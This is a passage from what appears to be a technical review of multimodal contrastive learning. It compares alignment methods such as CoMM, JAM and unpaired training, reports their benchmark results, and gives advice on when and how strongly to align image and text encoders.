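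The researchers also applied the method to a model that writes captions for COCO photographs. With the penalty at β = 0.1, the model's score for similarity to human captions (CIDEr) rose from 91.7 to 93.0, while its accuracy in finding the right caption for a photograph fell from 64.2% to 63.0%. At β = 0.3, both were lower than without the penalty (90.5 and 59.6%). Removing details that no caption mentions may help the model write captions, but too much compression also removes details that captions mention.

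*What to Align in Multimodal Contrastive Learning?* (Dufumier, Castillo Navarro and colleagues, 2025) presents CoMM, a method that fuses both modalities into one representation instead of aligning one with the other. CoMM makes two altered versions of the same input pair, for instance by cropping the images, and trains their fused representations to match. Further loss terms match each fused representation to one made from a single modality. Information unique to one modality can survive because both altered versions contain it, and synergy can survive because the network processes both modalities together.

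Dufumier and colleagues tested this on pairs of images that had the same shape but independent textures. Ordinary cross-modal contrastive learning captured the shape perfectly but lost the textures. The loss was more complete than in the experiments with images and factors. CoMM reached 99.9% accuracy on shape, 87.8% on texture (chance is 10%) and, in a separate experiment, 71.9% on a synergistic label (chance is 50%). Which information is kept depends on the alterations, and without cropping in one modality, accuracy on that modality's texture fell from 84% to 26%. CoMM therefore needs alterations that leave the relevant content intact, which is hard to guarantee when the later task is unknown.

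On real data, replacing cross-modal contrastive learning with CoMM raised accuracy from 47.8% to 67.5% on MOSI and from 53.5% to 63.9% on MUStARD, but made no difference on MIMIC, a set of medical records. Choi and Kwak instead divide representations among many small specialised networks and select the useful ones for each task. Accuracy was highest when they pruned an intermediate share of the connections.

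JAM, by Yoon, Yue and Kim (2025), leaves pretrained vision and language models unchanged and trains a small autoencoder on each model's output. Each autoencoder compresses the output to 256 numbers and reconstructs it, while an alignment loss pulls matching compressed representations together. The reconstruction loss discourages the autoencoders from discarding everything the modalities do not share. (The JAM paper has the same main title, *Escaping Plato's Cave*, as Hadgi and colleagues' study of 3D shapes.)

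Yoon and colleagues tested JAM on SugarCrepe, where a model has to choose between a photograph's correct caption and one with a detail replaced, added or swapped. CKA and similar scores barely distinguished sets of correct captions from sets of altered ones, so they could not reveal such errors. The table gives accuracy with DINOv2 and Gemma 2, where guessing would score 50%:

| Method | Replaced | Added | Swapped |
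|---|---|---|---|
| JAM, ordinary contrastive loss | 65.1% | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| JAM, contrastive loss with altered captions | 86.3% | 96.9% | 74.5% |
| JAM, Spread loss | 88.0% | 95.7% | 80.2% |
| JAM, Spread loss without reconstruction | 83.1% | 92.5% | 74.5% |
| Best pretrained CLIP-type model | 85.0% | 86.6% | 71.0% |
| CLIP, further trained on the same data | 74.6% | 92.7% | 67.2% |

The Spread loss first groups the correct and altered captions near the photograph, then separates them. Reconstruction adds 3 to 6 points, but most of JAM's advantage comes from training on altered captions. If the wrong caption always has something added, though, a model could learn to choose the plainer caption without using the photograph. Testing JAM on captions alone would show how much it relies on this shortcut.

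### Gains without pairs

Encoders can also benefit from structure shared across modalities without a loss that pulls matching examples together. In *Better Together*, Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025) train one network alternately on images and text. The modalities share the network's weights, but each has its own training target, and no image has a matching text.

Their theory treats every sample as a noisy measurement of fixed quantities, some of which affect both modalities. Suppose 100 images each measure one such quantity with a noise variance of 1, and 100 texts measure it with a variance of 4. The best estimate from the images has a variance of 1/100 = 0.01. Adding the texts reduces it to 1/(100 + 25) = 0.008, even if the texts are not paired with the images. A single text can also improve the estimate of a quantity that the images do not measure at all, which no number of extra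 images can do. The theory assumes that the relationship between the quantities and each sample is linear and known, whereas a real network has to learn it.

In the fully unpaired experiments, adding text improved image classification on all eight datasets, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. The gains were larger with labelled data. Average accuracy on nine image benchmarks rose from 81.5% to 84.0% when the researchers retrained the whole vision model, and from 45.5% to 51.4% when they trained only a classifier on one example per class. In these tests, however, the labels linked images and texts by class, though not item by item. The texts described the same classes as the images, and the classifier started from the average text representation of each class.

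Text unrelated to the images gave no improvement, which suggests that the gains come from shared content and not just from extra training. The results show that an image encoder can learn from text without having to match it, and so without pressure to discard information found only in images. They do not show that separate encoders converge, because the modalities share weights.

### When to align

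Encouraging alignment makes sense when the task depends on shared content, especially if labelled data are scarce, or when the application needs common coordinates, as in searching photographs with text. Even then, encoders trained on ordinary pairs may not capture the details that matter. JAM with a plain contrastive loss was only slightly better than guessing when a caption had two details swapped.

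When relevant content is partly shared and partly unique, alignment should be limited, with its strength λ chosen by performance on held-out labelled data. An alignment score cannot guide this choice, since in Fang and colleagues' experiments it kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. The values tried should include λ = 0 (no alignment). Each encoder may need its own value, because one can have more unique information to lose than another, as the text encoder did compared with the video encoder on MOSEI. Estimates of redundancy can help in choosing a starting value, but weak features can distort them, as on AVMNIST.

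Aligning only part of the representation is safer when later tasks are unknown or likely to need content unique to one modality. On Shihata's synthetic data, this approach scored less than 2 percentage points lower on the shared label than alignment alone, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The unaligned, or private, part is useful only if training makes it keep details that the other modality lacks, so developers should test whether it does. If the two inputs share almost no information, as with CLEVR's scenes and questions, it may be better not to align them and instead combine them in a later network.
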